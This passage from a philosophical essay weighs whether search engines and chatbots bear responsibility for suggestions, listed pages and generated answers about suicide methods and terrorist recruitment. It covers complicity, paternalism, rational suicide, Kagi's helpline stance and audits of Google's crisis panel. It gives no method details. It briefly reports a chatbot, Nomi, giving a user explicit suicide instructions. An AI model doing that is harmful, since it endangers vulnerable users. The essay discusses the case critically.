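None of this research isolates the effect of search engines. An offender's "internet use" may include private messages, videos, forums and social media, and court records seldom show which of these began with a search. No one knows, therefore, whether the "isis" suggestion of 2015 led anyone to join. For suicide, there is good evidence that published accounts can lead to more deaths and that the method affects who survives. By contrast, the case for withholding recruitment material depends much more on how terrible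 an attack would be than on evidence that withholding the material would prevent one.

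## Responsibility for suggesting, listing and answering

Even if information about methods makes some suicide attempts deadlier, a search company could deny responsibility for the harm because the searcher chose the words and somebody else usually wrote the page. Premise 3 of the argument for withholding is that the company is still responsible for its contribution. That could mean that the company deserves blame for a particular death, or only that it has a duty to prevent such harm where it can. The duty is enough for the argument, and it is easier to establish.

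### The mirror defence

Google's usual reply is that autocomplete suggestions "reflect real searches". The company has argued this in court. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, a former first lady of Germany, sued Google for defamation because autocomplete followed her name with words such as "escort". Miller and Record report in *Responsible epistemic technologies* that Google maintained its suggestions merely reflected what users were interested in. The two sides settled in January 2015, and Google removed the suggestions.

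The defence is right that users supply the words when a suggestion comes straight from the query log. But Google decides which searches to count, how much weight to give recent ones, and which to leave out, and other companies decide differently. Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, found that the two search engines suppress or modify queries differently. Baidu's users are mostly in China and no doubt type different things, but they don't decide what Baidu suppresses. In April 2013, Miller and Record typed "gay" into four search engines, and only Babylon, a small one, offered sexually explicit completions, though people surely typed such queries into the larger engines too.

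Google also maintains that a suggestion asserts nothing. This defence is reasonable in a defamation case, where the complaint is that readers will believe something false. It is much less relevant to suicide, because a suggested question about methods can do harm just by bringing the subject to mind. The suggestion also implies that other people have asked the question and that there are probably answers. Raicu's 2017 essay *Autocompleted* discusses the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who typed two words about Jews and got an antisemitic question that she had never thought of asking. Raicu concludes that Google provides questions as well as answers.

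Most people who typed "how can I join" in the invented log did not intend to add "isis", so for them that suggestion would not fit Google's description of autocomplete as a way to finish "the query you already had in mind".

The remaining defence is that nobody at Google picked the words. That may excuse the company the first time a dangerous suggestion appears, but not after someone has reported it. In *Google and its responsibility for search results*, Graham (2016) argues similarly that a company with so much power over what people read can't just blame the algorithm for Holocaust denial in its results and say it meant no harm.

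### Why Miller and Record hold the company responsible

Miller and Record work in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people depend on one another for knowledge. They start from the idea that our responsibilities depend on what we can do in practice. Nobody in 1210 could have built a telescope and learned that the moon's surface is rough, but by 1610 people could. Nobody has to do more than is practicable, but once a useful check becomes easy, people who skip it are usually being irresponsible.

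New technology can therefore create new responsibilities. Miller and Record identify six features of autocomplete that matter here:

| Feature | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Suggestions come from many people's searches | They can point out something useful, but a popular query may rest on a mistake |
| Software generates them without direct human involvement | Errors may go uncorrected |
| Choosing a suggestion makes it likelier to reappear | Sensational queries can spread like rumours |
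| People see suggestions involuntarily | Nobody can "unsee" one, such as a spoiler for a television series |
| Suggestions steer the inquiry | People who typed "first woman in space" got "Ride", the first American woman, and some followed it |
| Suggestions affect beliefs while a person is still typing | They interrupt a thought, like someone who keeps finishing your sentences |

Other technologies have some of these features. For example, advertisements reach people who didn't ask for them, and ordinary search results have a feedback loop. Miller and Record argue that only autocomplete has all six.

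Involuntary exposure matters most for suicide. Miller and Record cite research showing that people often forget where they read something, and that a message they had reason to dismiss can become more persuasive over time. Those findings concern beliefs, but someone could also remember a method after forgetting that it came from a search box. Google gave users no way to turn autocomplete off when Miller and Record were writing. Users can now turn off some predictions, but they still see them by default.

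They then ask who should prevent the harm. Searchers can't do it as a group, because they aren't organised and don't know what the others are typing. Individual searchers are also poorly placed to prevent it. Someone who asks why the Ferengi, a fictional species in *Star Trek*, are greedy may not believe that they are, and may learn from the results that the stereotype is false. Searchers don't know how their queries affect other people's suggestions, and they can avoid affecting them only by not searching. Each search also makes almost no difference.

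That last reason is weaker than it looks. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines hundreds of criminals who each give a little money to hire an assassin. Together they give far more than the assassin charges, so no single donation makes a difference, yet every donor seems liable for the murder. Bazargan-Forward's explanation is that people who cooperate towards a goal can be liable for what others do in pursuit of it. Ordinary searchers, then, are excused because they have no common goal. People who flood a search engine with a query to promote it do have one, and Miller and Record make an exception for them.

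The technology itself might also bear responsibility. The sociologist Bruno Latour has argued that devices can play a moral role, as a speed bump does when it slows an ambulance and a reckless driver alike. Miller and Record leave aside whether a machine can be a moral agent. They argue that software can't avoid harmful suggestions without supervision, because harm depends on context. For example, American parents ask Google whether a son is gifted 2.5 times as often as they ask about a daughter, although girls are 11% more likely to be in gifted programmes. The software would need the enrolment figures to detect the bias in suggestions based on these searches.

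This part of Miller and Record's argument is out of date. They thought that the software of the time faced "insurmountable difficulties" with context, but current language models contain a great deal of information about the world and can often distinguish an educational query from a dangerous one. By their principle, though, better software makes the company more responsible, because it makes the harm more practicable to prevent. People at the company still decide what the software should treat as harmful and how many mistakes to accept.

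That leaves the search company, which controls the whole system, monitors what people search for, and can remove a suggestion once it knows about it. It is therefore responsible for patterns across many searches, but not for everything that happens in each one. Its defenders might point out that thousands of programmers contributed to the software, that the company is remote from any one search, and that users behave unpredictably. Miller and Record accept that these facts excuse individual programmers and some unforeseen harms. The company's control is still a good argument for a duty to look for dangerous suggestions and remove them, but it does not justify blaming the company for a death that followed a suggestion nobody could have anticipated.

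### Extending the argument to danger

Miller and Record would remove at least three kinds of suggestion: those that result from organised attempts to manipulate the system, those that perpetuate damaging stereotypes about disadvantaged groups, and those that libel particular people. None of these covers danger to the searcher, because Miller and Record are mainly concerned with false and biased beliefs, whereas a suggestion about suicide methods may lead to accurate information.

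Miller and Record's reasoning extends quite well to dangerous suggestions. They imagine a father who is worried about his daughter's weight and wants to ask Google whether she is overweight. Suggesting the question might help him, but Google would also suggest it to nearly everyone else who typed "is my daughter", including parents who had never had the thought. They argue that the harm to those parents outweighs the help to him. A suggested question about suicide methods would also reach people who had something else in mind, and the possible harm is much worse than an unfounded worry about a child's weight.

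They reply to the charge of censorship by distinguishing between finding information you are looking for and being told, without asking, that it exists. Removing a suggestion affects only the second. This reply works just as well for suicide, but the argument also needs the premise that a search company should care about its users' safety as well as the accuracy of their beliefs. Google could hardly reject this premise, since it already bars dangerous suggestions.

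Their answer to the objection that reviewing suggestions is too much work doesn't apply well to dangerous suggestions. They would have companies concentrate on trending topics and large patterns, which suits stereotypes because stereotypes do most of their damage through repetition. But a dangerous suggestion can do serious harm the first time someone sees it, and filters are weakest on rare queries, so a company that reviewed only popular queries would miss some of the most dangerous ones.

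Miller and Record also decline to say whether search companies should correct what is on the web, so their argument doesn't settle what to do about listed pages. It doesn't cover generated answers either, so for those we need more general principles about contributing to harm.

### Four librarians

Four hypothetical librarians each have the same book of practical information about suicide methods. None of them knows anything about the reader's state of mind.

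| What the librarian does | Did the reader ask? | Whose words? | Online counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the book when the reader asks about sleep | No | The book's author | Suggestion |
| Fetches the book on request | Yes | The book's author | Listed page |
| Summarises the book aloud on request | Yes | The librarian | Generated answer |
| Says nothing when asked for the book | Yes | Nobody's | Refusal |

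Real librarians get such requests. Južnič (2001) tested whether staff in Slovenian public libraries were reluctant to provide material on ethically disputed topics, including suicide, and concluded that the quality of service mattered more than any ethical difficulty. Edili's *Ethical dilemmas for librarians and other information workers*, a collection of case studies, discusses a similar case under the international code of library ethics, which makes access to information the profession's core mission and rejects censorship. Those principles support a librarian who provides a book on request, but they give no reason to suggest the same book to someone who wanted to sleep better.

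Most people would probably judge the first librarian most harshly and find the second easier to defend than the third. Philosophers have drawn several distinctions that might explain why.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot explained the difference in terms of the sequence of events that leads to harm. In her view, someone does harm by starting the sequence or keeping it going when it would have stopped, but only allows harm by removing a barrier that would have stopped it or failing to step in.

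On this view, a librarian who volunteers the book may start a sequence of events that leads to harm, because the reader had asked about something else. A librarian who fetches it for a reader already planning a suicide only allows the harm, by removing a barrier, the reader's lack of information. Summarising the book removes that barrier more thoroughly. A librarian who stays silent leaves the barrier in place, but if the reader were visibly in distress, silence would also allow harm, because the librarian could have offered help.

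Warren Quinn instead asked whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act. Fetching a book and summarising one are both actions, so Quinn's distinction would count against both librarians. A search company that listed a page could not claim that it had merely allowed something to happen.

Fiona Woollard's account helps explain why the request matters. She connects doing harm with *imposition*, in which one person's behaviour intrudes on what belongs to another. Giving a reader an unrequested book is an intrusion, while giving them one they asked for is not obviously so. This fits Miller and Record's concern about involuntary exposure. But the argument assumes that the reader's request is a real choice, which is doubtful for some people in a crisis.

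Jonathan Bennett denied that the distinction between doing and allowing matters in itself. He thought killing usually seems worse than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid. Even if Bennett is right, harmful autocomplete suggestions remain hard to defend, because a company can withhold them with almost no burden on anyone.

### Intention and side effects

No search company wants its users to die. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, it can be permissible to cause a harm that one foresees but doesn't intend, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. The classic example contrasts a pilot who bombs a military target, knowing that some civilians will die, with one who bombs civilians to terrorise the enemy.

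Not intending a harm isn't enough to justify causing it, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists other conditions: the act must be acceptable in itself, the harm must not be the means to the good result, and the good must be great enough to compensate for the harm. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to reduce the harm where they can, even when doing so burdens them.

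A dangerous suggestion fails these last two tests. Autocomplete does a lot of good, and in one study that Miller and Record cite, it helped dyslexic people search as well as anyone else. But Google can remove suggestions about suicide methods and keep nearly all of that benefit. Listing a page is easier to defend, because removing it would take information away from nurses and researchers. Generating an answer falls between the two. It can help the same people, but the company controls every sentence and could often provide most of the benefit with less dangerous detail.

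Training software to win clicks raises a further problem. Quinn proposed that harm is harder to justify when an agent deliberately involves people in something that serves the agent's purposes and they are harmed as a result, even if the harm itself serves no purpose. If a company wants people to accept its suggestions, and accepting one leads a person to harm, the company profits from the same act that led to the harm. That looks worse than an ordinary side effect. On Quinn's view, the company would need a stronger justification, though not every such suggestion would be wrong.

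### Complicity

Critics often call technology companies complicit in what their users do. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. This definition fits terrorism well, because a search engine that helps a recruit find an armed group contributes to a wrong that the recruit and the group go on to commit.

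The idea of complicity fits suicide less well, because complicity requires someone else's wrongdoing, and few people now think of someone who dies by suicide as a wrongdoer. The wrongdoer may instead be a third person, such as someone who runs a page urging vulnerable readers to die, and a search engine that lists the page contributes to that wrong. But if a reader finds a method in a pharmacology textbook, the author has done nothing wrong, and the question is whether the search company harmed the reader or failed to protect them.

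Complicity comes in degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the two philosophers' framework, gives a formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

Here R is how responsible the accomplice is for their own act, B is how bad the wrong is, C is how much the act contributes to the wrong, and S is how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint contributes to a robbery, but R is zero, so the teller deserves no blame.

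Suppose a terrorist attack has a badness of 100, and a librarian who fully understands the situation (R = 1) shares none of the recruit's aims (S = 0). Fetching a book that contributes 0.03 to the attack scores 3, and summarising it so clearly that the contribution rises to 0.05 scores 5. If the librarian barely understood what the book was (R = 0.1), the 5 would fall to 0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones. The example shows how ignorance can excuse a company, and how the company loses that excuse once someone tells it about the problem.

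The formula leaves out whether the recruit asked for help. This is right for terrorism, because the victims did not ask for anything. Whether the information was volunteered or supplied on request therefore matters much less than it does for suicide, and how much the information contributes matters more.

A company might reply that the recruit, or the person planning suicide, would have found the information somewhere else. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, considers an arms dealer who defends a sale by saying that another dealer would have made it. Gardner thinks the defence fails because the dealer still has to justify their own sales. Other dealers' sales could help to justify these only if the dealer were selling to prevent the others from doing so, which is not why the dealer sells.

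This suggests that a search company can fairly defend its results by pointing to what searchers would otherwise have found if it ranks a sober medical page highly so that fewer people reach a site that encourages suicide. That defense doesn't apply if the company lists the page only because it is popular. The case for withholding information is weaker when people can find it elsewhere, but a company is still responsible for what it supplies, even if its competitors supply the same thing.

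### Is a suggestion worse than an answer?

The librarians suggest an order in which suggesting is worst, answering is next and listing is least bad. Listing has the most secure place because the searcher asked for it, unlike a suggestion, and somebody else wrote the page, unlike an answer. A company that lists a page is therefore better placed on at least one of these points than a company that suggests or answers, and worse placed on neither.

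There is a serious objection to the order of the other two. The first librarian handed over a whole book, but autocomplete offers only a question. A closer match would be a librarian who interrupts a reader to mention that many people ask about suicide methods. That would be shocking, but the reader would leave without instructions. The librarian who summarises the book gives the reader instructions, in words chosen for that reader. If the reader died by following them, most of us would think this librarian had done more to bring about the death than the one who interrupted.

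Quinn observed that a right can be easier to override and yet just as bad to violate. The police can sometimes enter a home without permission when an ordinary citizen may not, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no better than one by a burglar, and may be worse. Similarly, a company may find it easier to justify answers about suicide than suggestions about it, because some answers help nurses or worried parents, while hardly anyone needs the suggestions. But an unjustified answer can be worse than an unjustified suggestion, since it contributes more to the harm.

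Suggesting is the hardest of the three to justify, but answering can do the most damage when a company gets it wrong. A company should therefore withhold nearly all suggestions about suicide methods, whoever is typing, though it can allow some answers on the subject if it strictly limits practical detail.

Other cases are harder to defend than either. An AI Overview can appear when a person has only asked for a list of pages. If it described a suicide method, Google would have both written the description and offered it unasked. The same is true of a suggestion written by a language model instead of taken from the log of past searches, though a suggestion still contains only a question.

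Comparing matched cases has limits because, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out, a factor can matter in one pair and make no difference in another. A reader's request matters a lot when a librarian knows nothing about the reader, but much less when the reader has just said that they want to die. Chatbots often have that information.

### Answering for the suggestions that remain

A company that removes some suggestions might seem to approve of the rest. After Cadwalladr published her findings in December 2016, Google removed some of the suggestions she had criticised and left others, without explaining why. In May 2017, Raicu found four completions for "are jews", four for "are zoroastrians" and none for "are christians". When she tried "are christians" again, Google offered one completion, about whether Christians may eat pork. Raicu asked whether it was ethical to offer suggestions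 about some religions and not others.

Miller and Record think that a company that keeps a block list tacitly admits that some suggestions are unacceptable, that its software doesn't catch them all, and that staff can step in. The users Jhaver interviewed saw suggestions as the output of a system they couldn't inspect, and did not treat them as neutral. Someone who knows that Google filters its suggestions could reasonably assume that the ones they see have passed a check.

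The better view is that a company is responsible for a harmful suggestion because it can prevent the harm, not because it has removed other suggestions. If removing one suggestion made a company responsible for all the others, its safest policy would be to remove none. A company that has never removed a suggestion is just as able to do so as one that removes thousands, so it is no less responsible. Past removals are still evidence that a company could have acted, which makes it harder for the company to claim that the task was impossible.

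A company's responsibility for a harmful suggestion that still appears depends on why it is still there. If the filters missed a misspelling that nobody had seen before, the company may have done all it reasonably could. If it never tested its filters in Welsh or Urdu, it is at fault for not looking. If a user reported the suggestion and a moderator decided to keep it, the company should be able to defend that decision.

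Quinn's account makes the last case look even worse. He imagined a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone on the track, but lets it run because it is going where the passenger wants to go. Quinn thought that this passenger kills the person rather than merely letting them die, since the train is running on the passenger's behalf. Autocomplete also runs on its owner's behalf. A company that leaves a reported suggestion in place because people keep clicking on it can't say it merely failed to prevent the result.

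## Autonomy, curiosity and the right to information

A search company can share responsibility for a harm and still be right to provide the information, if withholding it would burden other people too much. Premise 4 of the argument for withholding is that the harm prevented outweighs this burden. People who want to die may object that the company is overriding a decision about their own lives, and everyone else may object that they are losing access to information to protect someone they have never met.

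### Hard and soft paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for paternalism: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, does so without their consent, and acts only because they believe it will make that person better off. Hiding pages about suicide methods from a person who wants to die would usually meet the last two. The first is harder to judge, because withholding information clearly interferes with someone only if they have a right to it.

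The encyclopedia gives the example of a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to use in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear whether the father interfered with anything. A withheld suggestion is similar, since nobody has a claim to have Google finish their sentence. Removing a page from search results is more like interference, because Google processes an estimated 14 billion queries a day, according to Common Sense Media, and many people will never find a page that it doesn't list.

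Removal also restricts people it isn't meant to protect, which philosophers call *impure paternalism*. A nurse who can't find a page can complain that she has lost access to information for somebody else's protection, but she has little reason to complain that Google is treating her like a child.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge, whom nobody can warn because he doesn't speak their language. A *soft paternalist* would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to end his life, the soft paternalist must let him go. A *hard paternalist* thinks it can be right to stop him anyway.

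The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed soft paternalism. He held that when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, others may give them information or point out flaws in their reasoning, but must respect any voluntary choice the person then makes. Another argument is based on consent. We all know we could become depressed, so we might agree in advance to short interventions to find out whether depression was behind a wish to die and, if so, try to treat it.

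A search engine can't question people as the soft paternalist questions the man at the bridge. YouTube's *Crisis resource panels* describes what may be the nearest equivalent, a page that can appear before the results of a search about a health crisis or emotional distress. It offers options for how to proceed, including contacting a crisis service. Permanently removing a page from search results is closer to hard paternalism, because it affects people whose choice is informed and settled as much as those in a passing crisis. It is still milder than dragging the man off the bridge, since the company only declines to help people find the page.

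### The case that some suicides are rational

In *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, Kennedy and Ramirez argue against what they call the Orthodox View, that a wish to die comes from mental illness and is therefore irrational. If that view were correct, a soft paternalist could accept almost any intervention.

They distinguish three motives for suicide. In *remedial* suicide, a person judges that living on would be worse for them than dying, as some terminally ill patients do. In *other-directed* suicide, the person wants to affect someone else, as when a soldier dies to save comrades or someone wants to hurt a partner. *Per-se* suicide, which they consider rare, expresses a person's autonomy or ultimate values.

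Kennedy and Ramirez consider a belief or desire rational if the person can give reasons for it that a community of other people would find intelligible. Those people don't have to agree with the reasons. An atheist, for example, can understand why a believer would accept martyrdom. But the reasons of a woman who was convinced that someone was taking her blood while she slept fail the test, because her evidence was spots on her arms that she agreed looked like freckles.

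Some wishes to die also fail this test, because the person wrongly believes that nobody cares about them or that a treatable illness is fatal. Kennedy and Ramirez argue that others pass it, including some held by people with a mental illness. Someone who has exhausted every treatment for a disease may become depressed as a result and still be reasoning well.

They would assess a social media post about suicide by asking whether it is intelligible, whether it reflects an accurate view of the person's life, whether the person is lucid, and whether the post fits the person's values. Facebook's detector couldn't have checked a post against the person's values, because Facebook protected privacy by analysing posts without information tied to individual users. A search engine that responds only to the words of a query has even less information.

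Kennedy and Ramirez also argue that nobody can build a neutral detector. Someone has to define risk, choose the training examples and decide what happens after a flag, and these decisions depend on disputed moral views. In one California survey, 75.6% of non-Hispanic white people supported physician-assisted death, compared with 59.6% of African Americans. In another study, South Korean students tended to believe that suicide was predictable but that people had no right to prevent it. Kennedy and Ramirez conclude that a company using one detector worldwide imposes a contested, largely Western view on all its users, and that algorithmic suicide prevention is largely unethical.

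This is a good argument against sending the police to someone's home, which can happen after Facebook alerts local services about a post. It is much weaker against gentler measures. Kennedy and Ramirez maintain that a company offering even an optional list of helplines assumes that wanting to die is irrational and wrong. But a hospital that offers every patient a chaplain isn't assuming that they are all religious, and a company can offer a helpline because some people will want it. The argument also shows only that some wishes to die are rational, while the case for a policy that applies to everyone depends on how many are.

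The philosopher Michael Cholbi criticises routine paternalism in *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (Blog of the APA, 2025). He grants that paternalism could be justified in principle, but only if it targets people who would otherwise attempt suicide, works better than measures they would agree to, and improves their lives overall. He thinks many measures fail at least one of these tests. Involuntary hospitalisation, for example, can leave people traumatised and less employable. Hiding a web page does far less damage, so it passes the last test more easily, but whether it works is much less certain.

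### Ambivalence, short crises and children

Even if some people rationally want to die, most of those who think about suicide also want to live. *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]* (Teismann, Britton and Forkmann, 2024) cites a survey in which 94% of suicidal people had at some time debated with themselves whether to live or die. In another study, half of those who had attempted suicide were still ambivalent during the attempt. The figure was 85.4% in a sample of 888 people described in *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts*.

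The wish to die can also change quickly. When researchers questioned people ten times a day for a week, 36% of the variation in active suicidal thoughts came from changes within the same person. Many of Deisenhammer's patients described ten-minute crises, which is hardly enough time to reach a settled decision.

Teismann and colleagues acknowledge that there is little high-quality research on ambivalence, and that most of what is known about attempts comes from survivors, who may differ from those who died. About 35% of survivors said they were glad to have survived, 14% to 22% regretted it, and most of the others had mixed feelings. Some people think about suicide for years, so a company can't assume that every crisis will soon pass.

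Someone can be torn about a decision and still be competent to make it, as people often are about marriage or surgery. But ambivalence about suicide is a good reason for delay, because waiting leaves the person able to change their mind. It supports withholding a suggestion, offering help and not volunteering details. It is a weaker reason for permanently hiding information from an adult who has thought about the decision for years.

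The case for paternalism is much stronger for children. Mill thought that interfering with a competent adult for the adult's own good needs justification, whereas with a child the burden falls on those who object. Young people in crisis can also be deeply ambivalent about dying. *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality* quotes one who wrote to a helpline, "I want to leave this world. But I don't want to die."

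Common Sense Media found in 2026 that 75% of American teenagers and tweens used AI answers in search results, so protections designed only for adults will miss many users. Children still need to read about suicide, especially if a friend has said something worrying. Vice reported that web filters in the UK had blocked suicide prevention and helpline sites. A filter for children should therefore block instructions and encouragement but allow other information about suicide.

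### Assisted dying

A delay that does little harm to someone in a short crisis can be cruel to someone with a few weeks to live. Where assisted dying is lawful, a terminally ill person may urgently need to know whether they qualify, how to apply and how long it will take. Their searches can use many of the same words as searches for suicide methods, such as words about death, medication and ending one's life. A filter that relies on those words could hide an official guide to the law.

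Kennedy and Ramirez say that people seeking a lawful assisted death would not be an appropriate target for intervention. A Futurism article about a pro-suicide forum also distinguishes the debate over assisted dying from the forum, whose users were mostly physically healthy.

A company can meet most of these needs without describing a method. Patients who use a lawful service need to know about eligibility, safeguards, palliative care and what to expect, while the service's clinicians handle the medication. The company can answer legal and medical questions fully and still withhold instructions for acting alone. It should do the same for relatives, and for people who live where assisted dying is illegal and want to follow the debate.

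This doesn't help someone who has a considered wish to die but doesn't qualify for assistance or lives where the law forbids it. A soft paternalist who knew all the facts might have to respect that person's choice. The best defence of withholding instructions is that a search engine can't distinguish this person from someone in a short crisis who types the same words. Like the nurse, the person with the considered wish loses something for someone else's protection, but may lose much more.

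### Kagi's refusal to add a helpline

Kagi, a search engine funded by subscriptions, has rejected even a helpline box, preferring to "stick to search being search". In a discussion on its feedback forum, Kagi argued that the box would be a moral bias, whereas its other interventions, such as ranking pages with many adverts lower, concern only search quality. It said that after one moral exception it would have no principled reason to refuse people who wanted warnings about killing animals, robbing banks or hacking computers. It added that much larger companies had failed to police results well, so "a 10 person startup" had little chance.

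Kagi's position has not changed in principle. The company still promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* to avoid setting a precedent for moral or political bias. In *Search Quality*, it acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about adding messages to results, and says it would rather leave such decisions to users or elected governments. It announced no helpline box in its product updates from the end of July to early November 2026.

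Kagi's circumstances have changed more than its policy. According to Kagi's *Changelog* (2026), it now has chatbot apps, and since November anyone can make 50 searches without an account. Limited resources are also a less convincing excuse than they were. In 2026 Kagi improved a weather box that recognises queries in more than 40 languages and animated its coin-flip box. A helpline box would take work to maintain, because the numbers differ by country and have to be right, but Kagi can clearly build one.

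The slippery slope argument includes both a logical claim and a prediction. The logical claim is that nobody who accepts a helpline box can consistently refuse other such boxes. But a company could add a box only when some searchers may be in immediate danger, a specialist service can help them, and the box leaves the results untouched. Those conditions cover suicide and poisoning, but not bank robbery. Some cases will be borderline, but Kagi already makes similar judgements when it decides how many adverts are too many or which sites are scams. In October 2026 it began blocking known scam sites for people who use its safe-search setting, instead of only ranking them lower.

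There is some evidence for the prediction that one exception will lead to pressure for more. Google's helpline box departed from its practice of delivering exactly what people searched for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Searching for suicide tips?* (2010), and it arrived alongside a similar box for poison control. YouTube's panels now also cover eating disorders. Exceptions do spread, but these spread to other health emergencies, where the same reasons apply. Kagi will receive requests for further warnings whether or not it adds the first, and it can refuse them on their merits.

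A user in the forum thread *Suicide results should probably have a don't do that widget like Google* proposed letting people choose which boxes they see. That would suit Kagi's preference for user control, but the helpline would need to be on by default because few people would enable it before a crisis.

Kagi's worry is much more reasonable as an argument against removing pages than against showing a box, which adds one link. Removal requires someone to judge novels, medical textbooks, news stories and personal accounts, and users can't see which pages were removed by mistake.

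The same defence is weakest when a company's own model writes the answer. In February 2025, USC Viterbi reported that the chatbot company Nomi had said it did not want to "censor" its product after the chatbot gave a user explicit instructions for suicide. Kagi was defending access to other people's writing, whereas Nomi could have stopped its product from writing instructions without silencing anyone else.

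### What other users lose

Some of the people who send these queries have strong reasons to ask, and the cost to them depends on what the company withholds:

| Who is asking | No suggestion | Page removed | Chatbot refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bereaved parent | Types the rest | May not find out what happened medically | Must search alone, and may reach a cruel page |
| Journalist | Types the rest | May not discover that a harmful site exists | Has to find and read the sources unaided |
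| Researcher | Types the rest | Gets a distorted picture of what is online | Loses help with summarising the literature |
| Person worried about a product at home | Types the rest | May miss a safety warning | May not learn what to do after an accident |

Suppose that autocomplete would have offered a 40-character query after the first 15 characters. Without the suggestion, the searcher has to type the other 25, which takes about eight seconds at three characters a second. Some people, including many with dyslexia, need longer, but they can still submit the query. If the search engine has removed a page from its results, no query will return it.

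A refusal deprives users of the most in a standalone chatbot, which has no list of pages to offer instead. Refusing to discuss suicide at all could also deny people at risk the help they came for. In a study cited in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), 3% of participants reported, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. These reports don't prove that the chatbot saved them, but they are a reason to keep talking to people in distress, though not to give them instructions for suicide.

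Most people in the table don't need instructions either. A bereaved parent may want to know whether their child suffered, and a worried parent needs to know that a product is dangerous and whom to call. Neither needs to know how to make a product more dangerous. A toxicologist might, but can use specialist journals. Curious people also have an interest, since nobody should have to justify wanting to understand a subject. A general explanation will satisfy most of them.

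Premise 4 therefore holds easily for autocomplete suggestions about methods, and fairly well for practical detail in generated answers. It fails for a policy of removing all pages that mention methods, because too many of those pages serve other readers. The case for removal is much stronger when a page both gives instructions and urges people to die, since a nurse or a grieving family can usually find the same facts somewhere less harmful.

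Google's policy is more permissive than that. After a 2021 New York Times investigation of the pro-suicide forum, Google told Futurism that it follows local law on what people should be able to find. Futurism replied that technology companies aren't governments and can remove whatever they like. That is a fair answer to the view that Google has no choice, but it doesn't show which pages Google should remove.

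### The freedom to ask about terrorism

Withholding recruitment material is mostly not paternalism, because its main purpose is to protect other people. The encyclopedia similarly distinguishes a ban on air pollution, which protects people who never agreed to breathe it, from a ban on making cigarettes, which protects smokers who accepted the risk.

The significance of a settled choice depends on whom it would harm. A soft paternalist has less reason to interfere with an adult who has calmly considered ending their own life, but everyone else has more reason to stop an adult who has calmly considered joining a group that kills civilians.

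For most searchers, the freedom to inquire is at stake. Citizens need to understand armed groups to judge their governments' response to them, and people from communities where recruiters are active may need to know how those recruiters operate. Some people may stop asking if they expect a search company to treat them as suspects.

This freedom protects access to history, ideology and reporting much more than access to a recruiter. A student can learn why people joined ISIS, and a parent can learn the signs of grooming, without finding out whom to contact. Historians of propaganda sometimes need the original material but rarely need to know how to join the group. A company can therefore withhold contact details and practical help with joining with little harm to honest inquiry, even if almost nobody who asks intends to join.

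## Crisis panels and redirected searches

A search company that decides against removing a page can still add something to the results, such as a helpline number or an advert for a video by someone who has left ISIS. The searcher loses no information, so objections based on autonomy and free inquiry are much weaker than they are against removal. It is less clear whether people in danger see the addition, and whether it changes what they do.

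### Who sees Google's panel

Google introduced its crisis panel in 2010, after an employee raised concerns about how easily people could find information on suicide methods. It soon covered 14 countries, and UK codes of practice now call for large search engines to show something similar. Google doesn't disclose how it decides which queries trigger the panel, so researchers have to submit queries and record what appears.

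Haim and colleagues did this in 2015 with their 1,200 simulated searchers, in six groups of 200. Two groups made potentially harmful searches, such as for methods, two looked for help with suicidal thoughts, and two searched for unrelated words. In each pair, one group also clicked on the top result. After a week, all 1,200 entered the same two neutral terms about suicide. Their search histories made so little difference that, for one of the terms, only 12 different pages appeared on the first page of results across all the searchers.

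During that week, the panel appeared for 11% of the help-seeking searches and for 25% to 31% of the harmful ones. The wording of the query did not explain who saw the panel.

The same researchers then compared countries. For Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019), in *Equal access to online information?*, software made about 1.2 million searches from servers in 11 countries in July 2017, each time in a fresh browser with no history. Scherr, Arendt and Haim, in *Algorithms without frontiers?*, repeated the audit in March 2021 and added six countries. The table gives the approximate share of harmful searches that produced a panel:

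| Country | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 92% | 100% |
| Canada | 0% | 100% |
| Germany | 22% | 90% |
| Japan | 36% | 92% |
| South Korea | 20% | 92% |
| Brazil | 20% | 27% |
| India | 11% | 9% |

Language explains much of the difference. The figures for India come from searches in Hindi. When the researchers searched from India in English in 2021, the helpline panel appeared every time, but it never appeared when they searched in Telugu. Sweden was one of the first 14 countries to get the panel, yet the 2021 audit never triggered it there. Google may have withdrawn it or failed to recognise the Swedish search terms.

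These rates are less precise than the number of searches suggests. The original lists had only 10 to 20 terms of each kind, so a country's rate could change by five to ten percentage points if a single term stopped working. The software also picked terms at random, but people use some terms much more often than others.

People who asked for help saw the panel less often. In the United States in 2021, it appeared for 68% of help-seeking searches in English and 25% of those in Spanish. In the UK the rate fell from around 68% in early March to 38% about three weeks later, so an audit can go out of date within a month. The gap may matter less than it seems because a search for help probably brings up support services anyway, but a panel could still tell people about a service they hadn't thought of. Most of the hospital patients whose search histories Moon and colleagues read had looked for some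 kind of help, but very few had searched for a crisis line.

Scherr and colleagues also describe two earlier studies of the effect of adding words to a query. Adding the name of a celebrity who had died by suicide stopped the panel from appearing, and adding a particular means of suicide made it appear much less often. These gaps are serious because suicides rise after news of a celebrity's suicide, and someone who names a means may be closer to acting than someone who types a general term.

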